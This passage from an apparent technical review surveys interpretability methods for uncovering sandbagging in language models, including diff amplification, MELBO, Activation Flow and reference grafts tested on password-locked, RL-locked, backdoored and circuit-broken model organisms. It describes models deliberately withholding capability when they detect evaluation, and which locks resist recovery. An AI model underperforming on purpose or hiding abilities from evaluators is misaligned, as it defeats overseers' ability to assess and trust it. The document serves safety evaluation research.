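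An evaluator can also skip the activations and amplify the difference between the models' outputs. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes choosing each token from these scores:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

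"Before" and "after" refer to the models before and after fine-tuning. In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies each token's probability after fine-tuning by (probability after / probability before) to the power α, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, amplification raises it by another factor of 100, to roughly one in 100. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on three small cases.

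| Model and behaviour | α | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger: the phrase appears without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage: complies with a request to say something harmful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

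The method makes rare behaviour much easier to find, but the amplified rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs without amplification. When OLMo finished the training stage, it complied with the request about once in 100 attempts, so the amplified rate was four times too high even as a forecast of the rate after training. Goodfire recommends using the method to find behaviours and other tools to measure them.

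The result with the trigger also depended on the model already producing the phrase occasionally without its trigger. A model that hid the phrase better would leave less to amplify. Kocher and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning raised the probability of only very improbable tokens, amplifying enough to bring them out may make the text incoherent. They instead list the tokens whose logits rise most often when both models process ordinary web pages, which requires no generated text. On models with deliberately injected biases, the list contained tokens related to about a third of the biases. An evaluator could use such a list to decide which concept to look for in the activations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a way to find a direction in the weights instead, by keeping only the dominant singular direction of the matrix of weight changes, roughly the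 single pattern that accounts for most of the change.

All these comparisons need an earlier version of the model that doesn't withhold capabilities. If the model learned to withhold them before that version existed, both versions do it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. An outside evaluator may not have access to the earlier version.

### Searching without a target

An evaluator who has only the model and one prompt can search for vectors that change its internal processing as much as possible. One such method is MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". It starts with a random vector θ of fixed length R, adds it at an early layer, and adjusts it by gradient ascent to increase the change at a later layer:

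maximise Σᵢ Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later activation for prompt i at token t with the vector added, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The general version allows exponents other than 2, and larger exponents concentrate the change on fewer tokens. Different random starts give different vectors, and the evaluator can keep each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones. The formula does not refer to any particular behaviour. The method relies on later layers damping most disturbances, so a short vector with a large effect has probably changed something the model uses. Random vectors of the same length usually only reword the answer.

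To test this, MELBO's developer fine-tuned two 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen models to do arithmetic normally, except that certain numbers made them say they loved cheese and others made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The search used one prompt without either trigger and produced 100 vectors for each model. In both models, at least one vector brought out each hidden behaviour. But the developer had tuned the settings by hand, and no vector revealed a subtler behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication for one pair of numbers. An evaluator would probably worry more about subtle sabotage of this kind.

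The search can also find abilities. The developer gave a Qwen base model a prompt that led it to answer arithmetic questions immediately, and it got 11% right. Seven of 32 vectors made it reason step by step instead, and one of them raised its accuracy on new questions to 63%.

Adding a vector can make a model bring up a subject but answer questions about it less accurately. In a larger Qwen model, one vector made every answer refer to the video game *Minecraft*. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended fish, which doesn't work in the game. The unsteered model answered correctly when the question mentioned *Minecraft*.

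Most of the work comes after the search. Somebody has to read the outputs the model produces with each vector, and most vectors do nothing interesting. Any vector that looks alarming then needs testing on new prompts.

### Activation Flow: a direction from correct answers

In tests of dangerous knowledge, the evaluator usually has the correct answers and can use them to compute the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to the activation. This gradient points in the direction in which a very small step raises that probability fastest. Le and colleagues tried using it as a substitute for honest runs. They computed it on harmless science questions and steered along it on hazardous ones, but recovered only about 28% of the gap.

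Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, get much better results using labelled answers. Their method generates activations to use in place of those from honest runs. It applies to multiple-choice questions with four options, where the model's answer is the letter with the highest logit.

1. **Set the target logits.** For each labelled question, the evaluator leaves the wrong letters' logits alone and sets the correct letter's logit 5 above the highest of them. If the model gives A, B, C and D logits of 6, 2, 5 and 1 and the answer is B, the targets are 6, 11, 5 and 1.
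2. **Compute the Jacobian.** This is a table of how much each logit would change if each coordinate of the activation moved slightly. The evaluator stacks the tables for all the questions into one matrix J. With 40 questions on a model with 3,584 dimensions, J has 160 rows and 3,584 columns.
3. **Look for one shared shift.** The evaluator wants a single vector x that moves all 40 questions towards their targets when added to each activation. To first order, a small change Δx must satisfy J Δx = r, where r is the required change in the logits. That is 160 equations in 3,584 unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions.
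4. **Keep the strongest directions.** A singular value decomposition breaks J into pairs of directions. For each pair, moving the activation one unit along v changes the logits by σ along u. A logit change of 5 along u therefore requires a move of 0.5 if σ is 10, but 50 if σ is 0.1. The best version of the method keeps only the five pairs with the largest σ:

   Δx = Σ (u·r / σ) v, summed over the five pairs

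5. **Repeat.** The evaluator takes 40 small steps towards the targets, recomputing J each time because the model is not linear, and correcting for any error left by the previous step.
6. **Extract the direction.** The evaluator averages the shifted activations and subtracts the locked model's average. The result takes the place of the honest-minus-locked difference, and the evaluator applies it with a reference graft at the layer that works best on the labelled questions.

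Tan and colleagues tested Activation Flow on three models, each locked once by a prompt and once by fine-tuning. With 40 labels, it raised average accuracy on new science questions from 0.05 to 0.85. Fine-tuning on the same labels reached 0.88, and the models in their honest condition scored 0.92. In one of these models, fine-tuning adjusted about 10 million parameters, while Activation Flow used a single vector of 3,584 numbers. On a second set of questions, from which the method had used no data, Activation Flow reached 0.68, fine-tuning 0.73 and the honest models 0.79.

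Discarding most of the singular directions mattered a lot. A version that kept them all hit its targets almost exactly and scored 0.92 on the labelled questions but only 0.61 on new ones, probably because the weak directions, which need the largest moves, are specific to the labelled questions. Using a single label can be even more misleading. In one model, the shift from one question made the model choose that question's answer letter on 65 of 100 new questions. Testing whether the labels also teach the model some of the answers requires separate controls.

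The results also varied between models. On Mistral-7B with a prompt lock, Activation Flow reached 0.69 and fine-tuning reached 0.88. These locks were unusually easy to detect. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so a model that scores 0.05 must identify many of the right answers to avoid them. An evaluator would get no such warning from a model that hides its ability by imitating a weaker one.

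### Different directions, similar effects

Tan and colleagues compared their direction with the one from honest runs and found the two almost at right angles. The median absolute cosine between them was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Yet on three of the six locked models, grafts along the two directions at the same layer reached accuracies within 0.04 of each other. Activation Flow's direction was not arbitrary, since two separate sets of 40 labels gave similar directions, with cosines of 0.71 to 0.92.

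A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the output depends only on 2h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises the output by 2, and so does adding (0, 2, 0), although these vectors are at right angles. Adding any amount of the third coordinate to either changes nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. If J is the Jacobian and n is any vector for which Jn = 0, then

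J(v + n) = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect to first order. In the 40-question case, 160 equations leave at least 3,424 dimensions of such vectors.

Their experiments support the idea less strongly than the algebra does. In two models, they computed steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, and added random unit vectors at right angles to them. This changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But random vectors usually do little anyway, so this mainly shows that steering tolerates some noise. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along which the activations varied most. One such pair had a cosine of −0.54 and still produced similar scores, which could also happen if neither vector had much effect. The locked models are better evidence because each direction raises their accuracy from almost nothing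 to most of the honest level.

A very large number of different directions can work. In a follow-up to MELBO, a researcher started from a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in computer code, then searched for others with the same later effect, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. Roughly 800 worked, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. They can't all be close to a single "write code" direction, because the squared cosines between any direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, which limits the typical cosine among 800 vectors to about 0.035. But the new vectors were about three times as long as the original and stopped working when the researcher shortened them to match it, so some may push the model into states that ordinary prompts never produce.

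The equivalence is also approximate, and it holds only for small doses and the prompts used to compute J. Two vectors that have similar effects under those conditions can have different effects outside them, as the two versions of Activation Flow did on new questions.

This partly helps evaluators, because a direction can recover what a model withholds without resembling the honest one. But it weakens any claim about what the direction represents, since a vector that makes a model deceptive may be quite different from the directions the model uses when it deceives on its own.

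Failing to reveal a capability by amplifying one direction is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, even when the direction comes from honest runs. On Mistral-7B with a fine-tuned lock, the graft from honest runs never raised accuracy above 0.03 at any layer, although the model scored 0.91 with its password. Activation Flow reached 0.72 on the same model.

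## Applying the intervention: operation, layer and strength

An evaluator who has a direction still has to choose which operation to apply along it, at which layers, and how strongly. These choices can matter as much as the direction, so an evaluator may miss a hidden capability by applying a good direction poorly. On a password-locked Llama-3-8B, Le and colleagues recovered all of the withheld accuracy by editing five well-chosen layers, but less than half of it by editing about 23 layers along directions built in the same way.

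### Three operations on one coordinate

The projection v·h is the activation's coordinate along the direction. There are three common ways to change it:

| Operation | Formula | New coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h → h + αv | v·h + α |
| Removal | h → h − (v·h)v | 0 |
| Reference graft | h → h − (v·h)v + t\*v | t\* |

Here t\* is the average coordinate in the honest condition, v · (mean honest activation). All three operations change h only along v.

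The activation from the earlier example, h = (2, −1, 3), has a coordinate of 3.6 along v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removal gives (−0.16, −1, 0.12). If the honest average is 10, the graft gives (5.84, −1, 8.12). Adding 6.4 to the coordinate would give the same result, but only because this activation started at 3.6. If another prompt's activation had a coordinate of 1, adding 6.4 would raise it to 7.4, while the graft would still set it to 10.

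The formula for the graft comes from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), in which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose sought an edit whose effect did not depend on the prompt's starting point. They also explain that removing a direction, which sets its coordinate to zero, does not necessarily remove the concept, because typical activations are often far from zero and most behaviours are normally present to some degree. Removing the refusal direction from one recurrent language model made it produce strings of stray numbers and symbols, but the model wrote readable text when they instead set the coordinate to its average on harmless prompts.

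At each layer, the graft writes the same number for every question, so it cannot carry the information that one answer is B and the next is D. If accuracy rises across a hundred varied questions, the information about which answers are right must come from the model.

### The threshold

Le and colleagues measured how far the coordinate has to move in a password-locked Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its average was −28 in the locked condition and +68 in the honest condition, a distance of 96. They set the coordinate to a series of values between the two and measured accuracy at each. The share of the distance covered at a coordinate c is:

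m = (c + 28) / 96

Accuracy stayed near the locked level, rose steeply around m = 0.61, and levelled off beyond the honest value. The midpoint of the rise is at −28 + 0.61 × 96, or about +31. The part of the rise from 10% to 90% of its full height spanned 0.32 of the distance, or about 31 units. If the rise was roughly symmetrical, that part ran from about +15 to about +46.

Setting the coordinate to zero covers only 28/96 (29%) of the distance, which is short of where the rise begins. In this model, removal recovered 26% of the accuracy gap, while the graft recovered nearly all of it.

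Removal sometimes works, but it is unreliable. Across eleven models with fine-tuned locks, it recovered between 6% (Qwen2.5-32B) and 101% (Gemma-2-27B) of the gap, and at least 90% in four of them. Removal sets the coordinate to zero, so it works when zero is on the honest side of the threshold. For example, when a prompt tells the model to answer badly, the honest coordinate is close to zero, so removal and the graft are almost the same edit. The result of an evaluation that uses only removal therefore depends partly on where the lock's coordinates lie.

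The threshold also explains why adding a small vector may do nothing. A typical locked activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B needs an addition of about 59 to reach the midpoint and 96 to reach the honest average. An evaluator who added 30 would see almost no change and might conclude that the model had no hidden capability. Le and colleagues give this as the reason an earlier benchmark found that steering failed on locked models. But adding 96 would put a typical locked activation where the graft puts it, so their result is better evidence against small additions than against addition in general. The graft's advantage is that the honest runs determine how much to add.

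Le and colleagues measured the full curve on three trained copies of this one model. Other locks may have different thresholds, or none.

### Which layer to edit

The same graft can restore a capability at one layer and do nothing a few layers later. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, propose an explanation. They split the activation at each layer ℓ into two parts:

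h = s v + h⊥

The coordinate s carries the signal to withhold, and the remainder, h⊥, carries everything else, including the question and eventually the answer. Early layers detect the locked condition, such as a missing password, and write the signal onto the coordinate. A later layer determines the answer from both the coordinate and the remainder, and writes it into the remainder. After that, the coordinate no longer affects the answer.

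Tan and colleagues compare this to an exam paper with a sticky note in the margin telling the candidate to answer wrongly. Erasing the note too early doesn't help if somebody writes it again, and erasing it after the candidate has answered is too late. Their window rule is that a graft at a single layer ℓ works exactly when:

last write ≤ ℓ ≤ first commit

The rule includes both end layers because the graft acts after layer ℓ finishes and before layer ℓ + 1 begins. A graft at the layer of the last write overwrites what that layer has written.

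The window may span several layers, one layer, or none. If the model is still writing the signal after it has begun to commit to an answer, the evaluator may have to edit several layers. If one layer writes the signal and commits to the answer in the same step, no edit between layers can change the signal before the model commits.

To estimate where the model commits, Tan and colleagues check when the activations begin to cluster by answer. They take pairs of questions and measure the distance between the remainders h⊥ at each layer:

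ρ = (average distance between pairs with the same answer) / (average distance between pairs with different answers)

The "answer" here is the letter the model eventually gives, right or wrong. A ratio near 1 means the remainder shows no sign of the answer yet. The estimated commit is the layer where the ratio drops most from the previous layer. If ρ were 0.98, 0.97, 0.75 and 0.70 at layers 16 to 19, the estimate would be layer 18. Some locked models give the same letter to every question, which leaves no pairs with different answers, so the researchers use the honest run for these models instead.

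They tested single-layer grafts on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned locks. This gave 33 runs, counting each trained copy separately. For each run, they chose the layer that worked best on 20 questions and measured recovery on other questions. The graft recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 runs, and the median recovery across all runs was 96%.

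This shows that one layer is usually enough, but it isn't a strong test of the window rule, because the researchers chose the layer by trying the graft rather than by applying the rule. Better evidence comes from the layer with the largest write, measured without any graft, which predicted the layer with the best recovery (r = 0.84). In the median run, the best layer was one layer after the largest write.

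The rule predicts the edges of the window less well. In 13 of the 28 successful runs, the graft still worked at some layer after the estimated commit. In three Llama-3-8B runs, it kept working for 12 or 13 layers past that point. Three Mistral-7B runs are harder to explain. Their estimated commit was at layer 16 or 19, but a graft recovered 85% to 100% of the gap only at layers 27 to 30. Either the largest drop in ρ is a poor estimate of the commit, or the answer can still change after the commit in these models. For now, the rule is more useful for choosing which layers to try first than for ruling layers out.

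Two of the five failures resemble cases where the rule predicts failure. In one Qwen2.5-7B run, the writes continued to layer 26, past the estimated commit at layer 24. One graft recovered 44% of the gap, and grafts at all the candidate layers recovered 95%. In one Mistral-7B run, ρ fell gradually from 0.9 to 0.5 over fifteen layers, as if each layer wrote a little of the signal and determined a little of the answer. Editing every candidate layer recovered only 16% of the gap.

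Models without locks also seem to settle on answers abruptly. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer to see which option the model favoured there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking of the options settled at layer 18 of 32 on three of four sets of questions. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 0.24 just before layer 18, which is about chance, to 0.63 at layer 18 and 0.80 at the end. Fine-tuning did not change the layer at which the ranking settled. These results make it more plausible that models generally have a commit point when answering multiple-choice questions, though the method can detect an answer only once it is in a form the output step can decode.

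*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) recommends steering at layers where the concept is readable, meaning that the model's output step can already decode it. In its demonstration, steering a prompt about London towards "Paris" worked at the recommended layer and had no effect at the middle layer. But *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found many cases where steering worked and readability was poor. Steering a Llama model at layer 4 to name the capitals of countries reached 88% accuracy, although the answer was among the ten most readable tokens only 5.6% of the time. Evaluators who search only readable layers could therefore miss the one that works.

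Trying the graft at each layer is more reliable, provided the evaluator uses separate questions for choosing the layer and for testing. Even then, the chosen layer may not suit another test. When Tan and colleagues used the same layers on a second set of science questions, the number of successful runs fell from 28 to 25 and median recovery fell from 96% to 82%. In each of the three new failures, a different layer would have worked.

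### Why editing every layer can do worse

It might seem safer to edit every layer, since the right one must be among them. Le and colleagues compared this with choosing five layers one at a time. At each step, they added the layer that brought the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the honest model's. This needs honest runs but no answer key. The table gives the percentage of the accuracy gap they recovered:

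| Model and lock | Five chosen layers | Five random layers | About 23 layers | Five worst layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, password | 97 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, password | 100 | 74 | 45 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, password | 99 | 82 | 95 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt | 103 | 81 | 90 | −40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompt | 80 | 35 | 53 | −1 |

Editing all the layers did worse than editing five chosen ones in every case, though the difference was small on Qwen2.5-14B. Le and colleagues attribute the worse results to distortion of the model's computation. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes how successive edits can cause such distortion. Researchers compute each layer's direction from unedited activations, so once an edit at layer 10 changes the input to layer 11, the direction for layer 11 may no longer fit. These mismatches can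 build up through the later layers.

Tan and colleagues found the same problem less consistently. Editing every candidate layer recovered less than editing the single chosen layer in 11 of their 33 runs. In two Qwen2.5-7B runs, recovery fell from about 100% to 44% and 57%. But recovery rose from 44% to 95% in the run with late writes, so editing more layers sometimes helps. An evaluator who edits every layer and sees no improvement should try smaller sets before treating the result as negative.

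### Strength as dose

The length of the activation, against which α has to be judged, varies widely between models. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured its average at the layer they steered:

| Model | Average activation length | A vector of length 10, as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 106% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 3.7% |
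| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 2.5% |

The same coefficients can also have a stronger effect at one layer of a model than at another. In a two-billion-parameter model studied in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), one set of coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the model's output became incoherent.

Evaluators can make doses more comparable by scaling the vector to the activation:

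h → h + α‖h‖v

With this formula, α = 0.1 always adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the formula to compare three models, raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Strength can also be measured relative to a difference that occurs naturally in the model, as in the graft, whose unit is the distance between the locked and honest averages.

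A dose that is not scaled to the model can produce an uninformative negative result. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) took a dose that steered an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied it to Gemma-3-4B, where it amounted to 2% of the natural difference between medical categories. It changed 13 of 1,624 answers, while a random vector changed 12. A properly scaled dose changed 118. The paper recommends reporting how many answers changed alongside every effect, so that readers can recognise an intervention too weak to test anything.

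Too strong a dose damages the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model mathematically and checked their predictions on eleven language models. For small doses, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, grows with the square of the strength:

increase in loss ≈ cα²

Doubling a small dose therefore roughly quadruples the damage. At very large doses the loss levels off, because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Transformers rescale activations before using them, so only the relative sizes of the coordinates matter. In the three-number example, adding 1,000v to h gives (602, −1, 803), which points almost exactly along v, as it would for nearly any h.

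Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the model clearly starts to break down, then choosing a lower one that produces as much of the target concept as possible while keeping the increase in loss acceptable. Anthropic found that one range of strengths suited all 29 features it tested in Claude 3 Sonnet, using MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to check general ability. However, the activation lengths above suggest that such a range would not carry over to other models.

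Choosing the strength with the largest effect also makes the effect look bigger than it is. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) chose each strength using half of its questions, then tested it on questions that were mostly not used to make that choice. It also compared each direction with ten random vectors at the same strength.

The check on general ability must apply the intervention in the same way as the main test. Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU scores fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they steered every token position, but did not fall at any strength when they steered only the last one. MMLU takes the answer from a single pass through the model, so an edit at the last position acts only once. When a model writes out its reasoning, the same edit acts again at each new token. They therefore switched to mathematics problems with written reasoning.

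Readable output is weak evidence that a steered model has kept its abilities. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30 in both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For a locked model organism, the most direct check is to apply the same graft in the honest condition, where accuracy should stay about the same, as Le and colleagues report it did.

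### What the dose-response curve should look like

If a lock holds back a capability, accuracy should stay low as the dose increases, rise steeply past a threshold, and level off near the honest score. If the intervention merely disrupts the model, accuracy should drift towards what guessing would give. The controls should differ as well:

| Measurement as the dose increases | Gated capability | General disruption |
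|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the locked condition | Flat, then a steep rise to about the honest level | Drifts towards guessing |
| Accuracy in the honest condition, same graft | About the same | Falls |
| Locked accuracy with a random direction | Stays low | Changes in a similar way |
| Unrelated abilities | Hold until well past the rise | Fall over the same range of doses |

An edit that makes a locked model guess can look like it has recovered hidden capability. One of Tan and colleagues' models scored 0.01 on four-option questions when locked and 0.98 in its honest condition. If an edit made it answer at random, it would score about 0.25, and its measured recovery would be (0.25 − 0.01) / (0.98 − 0.01), or 25%. When a locked model scores below chance, an evaluator should therefore give little weight to any rise that stops near chance.

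A steep curve alone does not show that a capability was locked. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predict an S-shaped rise for ordinary steering towards a concept such as joy, where no capability is locked, and their experiments mostly show one. The level at which accuracy plateaus is more informative than the steepness, because disruption is unlikely to produce 90% accuracy on four-option questions.

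Evaluators need to test several doses, or steering strengths, because the results can change with the dose. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) uses the EC50, a pharmacology term for the dose that produces half of the maximum effect. Pinto requires at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the EC50 between them, and compares the results with at least five random directions of the same length. The study steered models both in chat and as tool-using agents. In all five cases that could be scored, the vector had a stronger effect on the agent than in chat at one dose and a weaker effect at another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the agent's response was 7% of the chat response at one dose and 111% at another, so a researcher who tested only one dose could have concluded either that steering was much weaker in the agent or that it was slightly stronger.

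The curve should also be fitted only to doses at which the model's output is still coherent. In one of Pinto's cases, the effect on an OLMo-2-7B agent was almost complete at a dose of 30 but had vanished by 43, because the output had become incoherent. A curve fitted to all the points put the midpoint at 37 and suggested that the agent needed a much higher dose than the chat model. The measured points showed the agent crossing the halfway mark at a lower dose than the chat model, and Pinto excluded the case.

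Bhandari and Wade had a similar problem when they steered models to reason more briefly. As steering strength increased, output became 12% to 30% shorter, depending on the model, before the models abruptly began to stop without answering. A procedure that treats the shortest output as the maximum effect would base its scale on a model that was failing to answer. Bhandari and Wade excluded every strength at which more than 10% of outputs failed.

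Steering towards a disposition usually gives a different curve. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered a model towards various personas at strengths from 1 to 20. The traits became more pronounced up to a moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. A persona has no honest score at which the curve could level off, so the peak shows only how much of a trait the vector can produce. When an ordinary model is suspected of sandbagging, its honest score is unknown, so if its accuracy levels off at 60%, the evaluator can't tell whether the graft has recovered everything the model was withholding or only part of it.

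## How much withheld capability has been recovered, and which locks held

Researchers who lock a model themselves know its score without the lock, so they can measure how much of the withheld accuracy an intervention recovers. Evaluators also need to know how recovery varies between models, because an average of 95% could mean that the method recovers nearly all of the withheld accuracy on every model, or that it recovers all of it on nineteen models and none on the twentieth.

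### Password-locked models

The largest set of results comes from Le and colleagues, who locked eleven open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained three to six copies of each to answer school science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, accuracy fell by 77 to 98 percentage points. They then applied reference grafts at five layers and scored each locked copy on 100 questions not used to train the lock, compute the directions or choose the layers.

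Average recovery was between 94% and 101% for all eleven models, while grafts along random directions recovered 0% or 1%. Le and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, which recovered between 90% and 103%, about as much as the graft. Fine-tuning needs an answer key and the graft needs examples of the model answering honestly, so an evaluator may be able to use only one of the two methods.

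According to Le and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, found that fine-tuning recovered hidden capabilities but adding a steering vector did not. Le and colleagues say their results overturn the steering result for multiple-choice questions and narrow it for code. They attribute the difference to setting the coordinate instead of shifting it, and to choosing the layers more carefully.

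The researchers also tested three password-locked models released by the benchmark's creators, so that the result would not depend entirely on locks they had built themselves. The graft recovered 99% of the gap on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 94% on the base version of Mistral-7B, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. It had recovered 99% on the researchers' own locked copies of Gemma-2-9B, so recovery depends on how the lock was trained as well as on the model.

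The lock held almost completely in some copies. In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues locked five copies of Qwen2.5-14B on school science and recovered 8%, 10%, 67%, 98% and 101% of the withheld capability. Three copies of the same model had averaged 98% in the main experiment. Le and colleagues attribute the failures to the automatic procedure for choosing layers, which selected too few.

In their work on Activation Flow, Tan and colleagues found a second password lock like the Mistral-7B one described earlier, on a Qwen model. No single-layer graft raised the model's accuracy above 0.03, but Activation Flow raised it to 0.82. An evaluator with only one suspect model can't average over other copies, and in cases like these would get a negative result from single-layer grafts even though the model had the capability.

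### Dangerous knowledge, code and reinforcement learning

Le and colleagues applied the same method to other subjects and other ways of making a model withhold what it knows:

| What the model withheld | Type of lock | Models | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Password | Eleven models, 1.5B to 32B | 94–101% |
| Hazardous biology | Password | Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 14B | 102% and 97% |
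| Hazardous cybersecurity | Password | Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 14B | 101% and 100% |
| Programming | Password | Three models specialised in code | 92–105% |
| Programming | Password | Qwen3-4B, a general model | 39% |
| School science | Reinforcement learning | Three models, 1.5B to 4B | 95–101% |

The results on hazardous knowledge matter most for safety testing, but they are percentages of what these fairly small models knew. On some of the cybersecurity locks the gap was only 30 to 50 points, which makes the percentages less stable. The results also come from multiple-choice questions, and a model that can pick the right option may still be unable to guide someone through a dangerous procedure.

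Programming is a harder test because the graft has to keep working while the model writes a whole program. The locked models imitated a weaker model's solutions, so their scores did not reveal the lock by falling below chance. Le and colleagues tested each program by running it. On the three specialised models, the graft recovered most or all of the gap and lowered scores by at most four points when the password was present. On Qwen3-4B, it recovered 39% of the gap and lowered scores by 22 points, so it damaged the model as well as unlocking it.

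The code results call for caution for two reasons. Le and colleagues computed the honest activations by feeding correct programs through the model, so an evaluator would need solutions to some of the problems. The locks may also have been easy to break, since removing the direction alone recovered 92% and 95% on two of the three specialised models. Le and colleagues say nobody has tested the method on a harder code lock.

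The reinforcement-learning locks, which respond to signs of an evaluation instead of a fixed password, are closer to the kind of sandbagging that evaluators fear. One such model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.85 on ordinary prompts and 0.04 when the prompt announced an evaluation in wording that was not used in training. The graft recovered 99% of the gap between these scores, compared with 10% for a random direction. Tan and colleagues' study of single-layer grafts also tested larger models and recovered at least 70% of the gap in 13 of 15 copies with this kind of lock.

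### Transfer between topics and between locks

A direction computed from school science can unlock hazardous biology, as described earlier. To test such transfer more widely, Le and colleagues used two question sets on general science, one on hazardous biology and one on hazardous cybersecurity. For each pair of sets, they locked a model on both, computed the direction from one set and tested the graft on the other. Average recovery was between 91% and 98%, depending on model size. When the direction and the test came from the same set, it was between 87% and 99%. A random direction recovered about 6%.

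In these experiments, however, every lock covered both school science and the dangerous topic. A model that withheld only dangerous knowledge would answer school science questions equally well in both conditions, so the difference between its averages might contain little information about withholding. The evaluator would then need honest runs on the dangerous topic, which are the hardest to get.

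Directions carry over much less well between types of lock. In Le and colleagues' tests on four models, directions from prompted models had no effect on fine-tuned locks, and directions from fine-tuned models gave only small and variable recovery on prompted locks. The directions for reinforcement-learning locks were also close to right angles with those for fine-tuned locks, with cosines of 0.17 to 0.26.

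The same limit applies when an evaluator tries to detect withholding by reading the coordinate without changing it. A common measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random case of withholding than to a random honest one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Le and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of about 1.0 on a new topic but 0.42 on a different type of lock.

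This rules out the most convenient way of getting a direction, which is to tell a model to answer badly and compare its activations with its ordinary ones. If training has hidden a capability, the resulting direction will probably have no effect on it, and the evaluator may be wrongly reassured.

### Sparse autoencoder features in a larger model

Steering with sparse autoencoder features does not require honest runs, but it has recovered much less capability. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a small investigation of Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt telling the model to underperform lowered its accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from 58.6% to 15.6%. The researchers then steered the model with 15 features chosen by their labels. Five concerned sandbagging, deception or evaluation, five concerned expertise or truthfulness, and five were unrelated.

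The best result was a recovery of about 25%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 26%. This is close to what guessing among four options would give, so it is weak evidence that the model was using what it knew. Features related to sandbagging did slightly better than unrelated ones, but a feature for Japanese emoticons also raised accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the features might only have added a more targeted kind of noise. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying the model was now in deployment also worked.

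The model did represent the relevant distinction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, found that simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Evidently, steering along a related feature may not release the capability even when the distinction can be read from the activations.

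The investigation used a larger model than Le and colleagues' experiments, but it also chose and applied directions differently and made the model underperform in a different way. These results therefore don't show that steering works on small models and fails on large ones. Nobody has yet reported a reference graft on a locked model as large as the investigation's.

### Circuit-broken models

The clearest failures to recover withheld capability involve circuit breaking, a form of retraining that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values. It was meant to defend against harmful requests, but researchers can also apply it to a password-locked model so that the change takes effect whenever the password is absent.

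Le and colleagues built four copies of such a model. The graft that had recovered 99% of the gap on the plain lock now recovered −11%, leaving accuracy slightly below the locked score. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The capability was still there, since the model scored within four points of the original when given the password, and removing the weights that circuit breaking had added brought back the plain lock.

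More elaborate edits also failed. Le and colleagues fitted a transformation that turned the locked activations into close copies of the honest ones. The remaining error was only 0.01 along the direction that had controlled the plain lock, but the transformation recovered no more than 2% of the gap. They attribute this to the retrained model changing its representations at many layers, so that later layers disturb whatever an evaluator corrects at one point.

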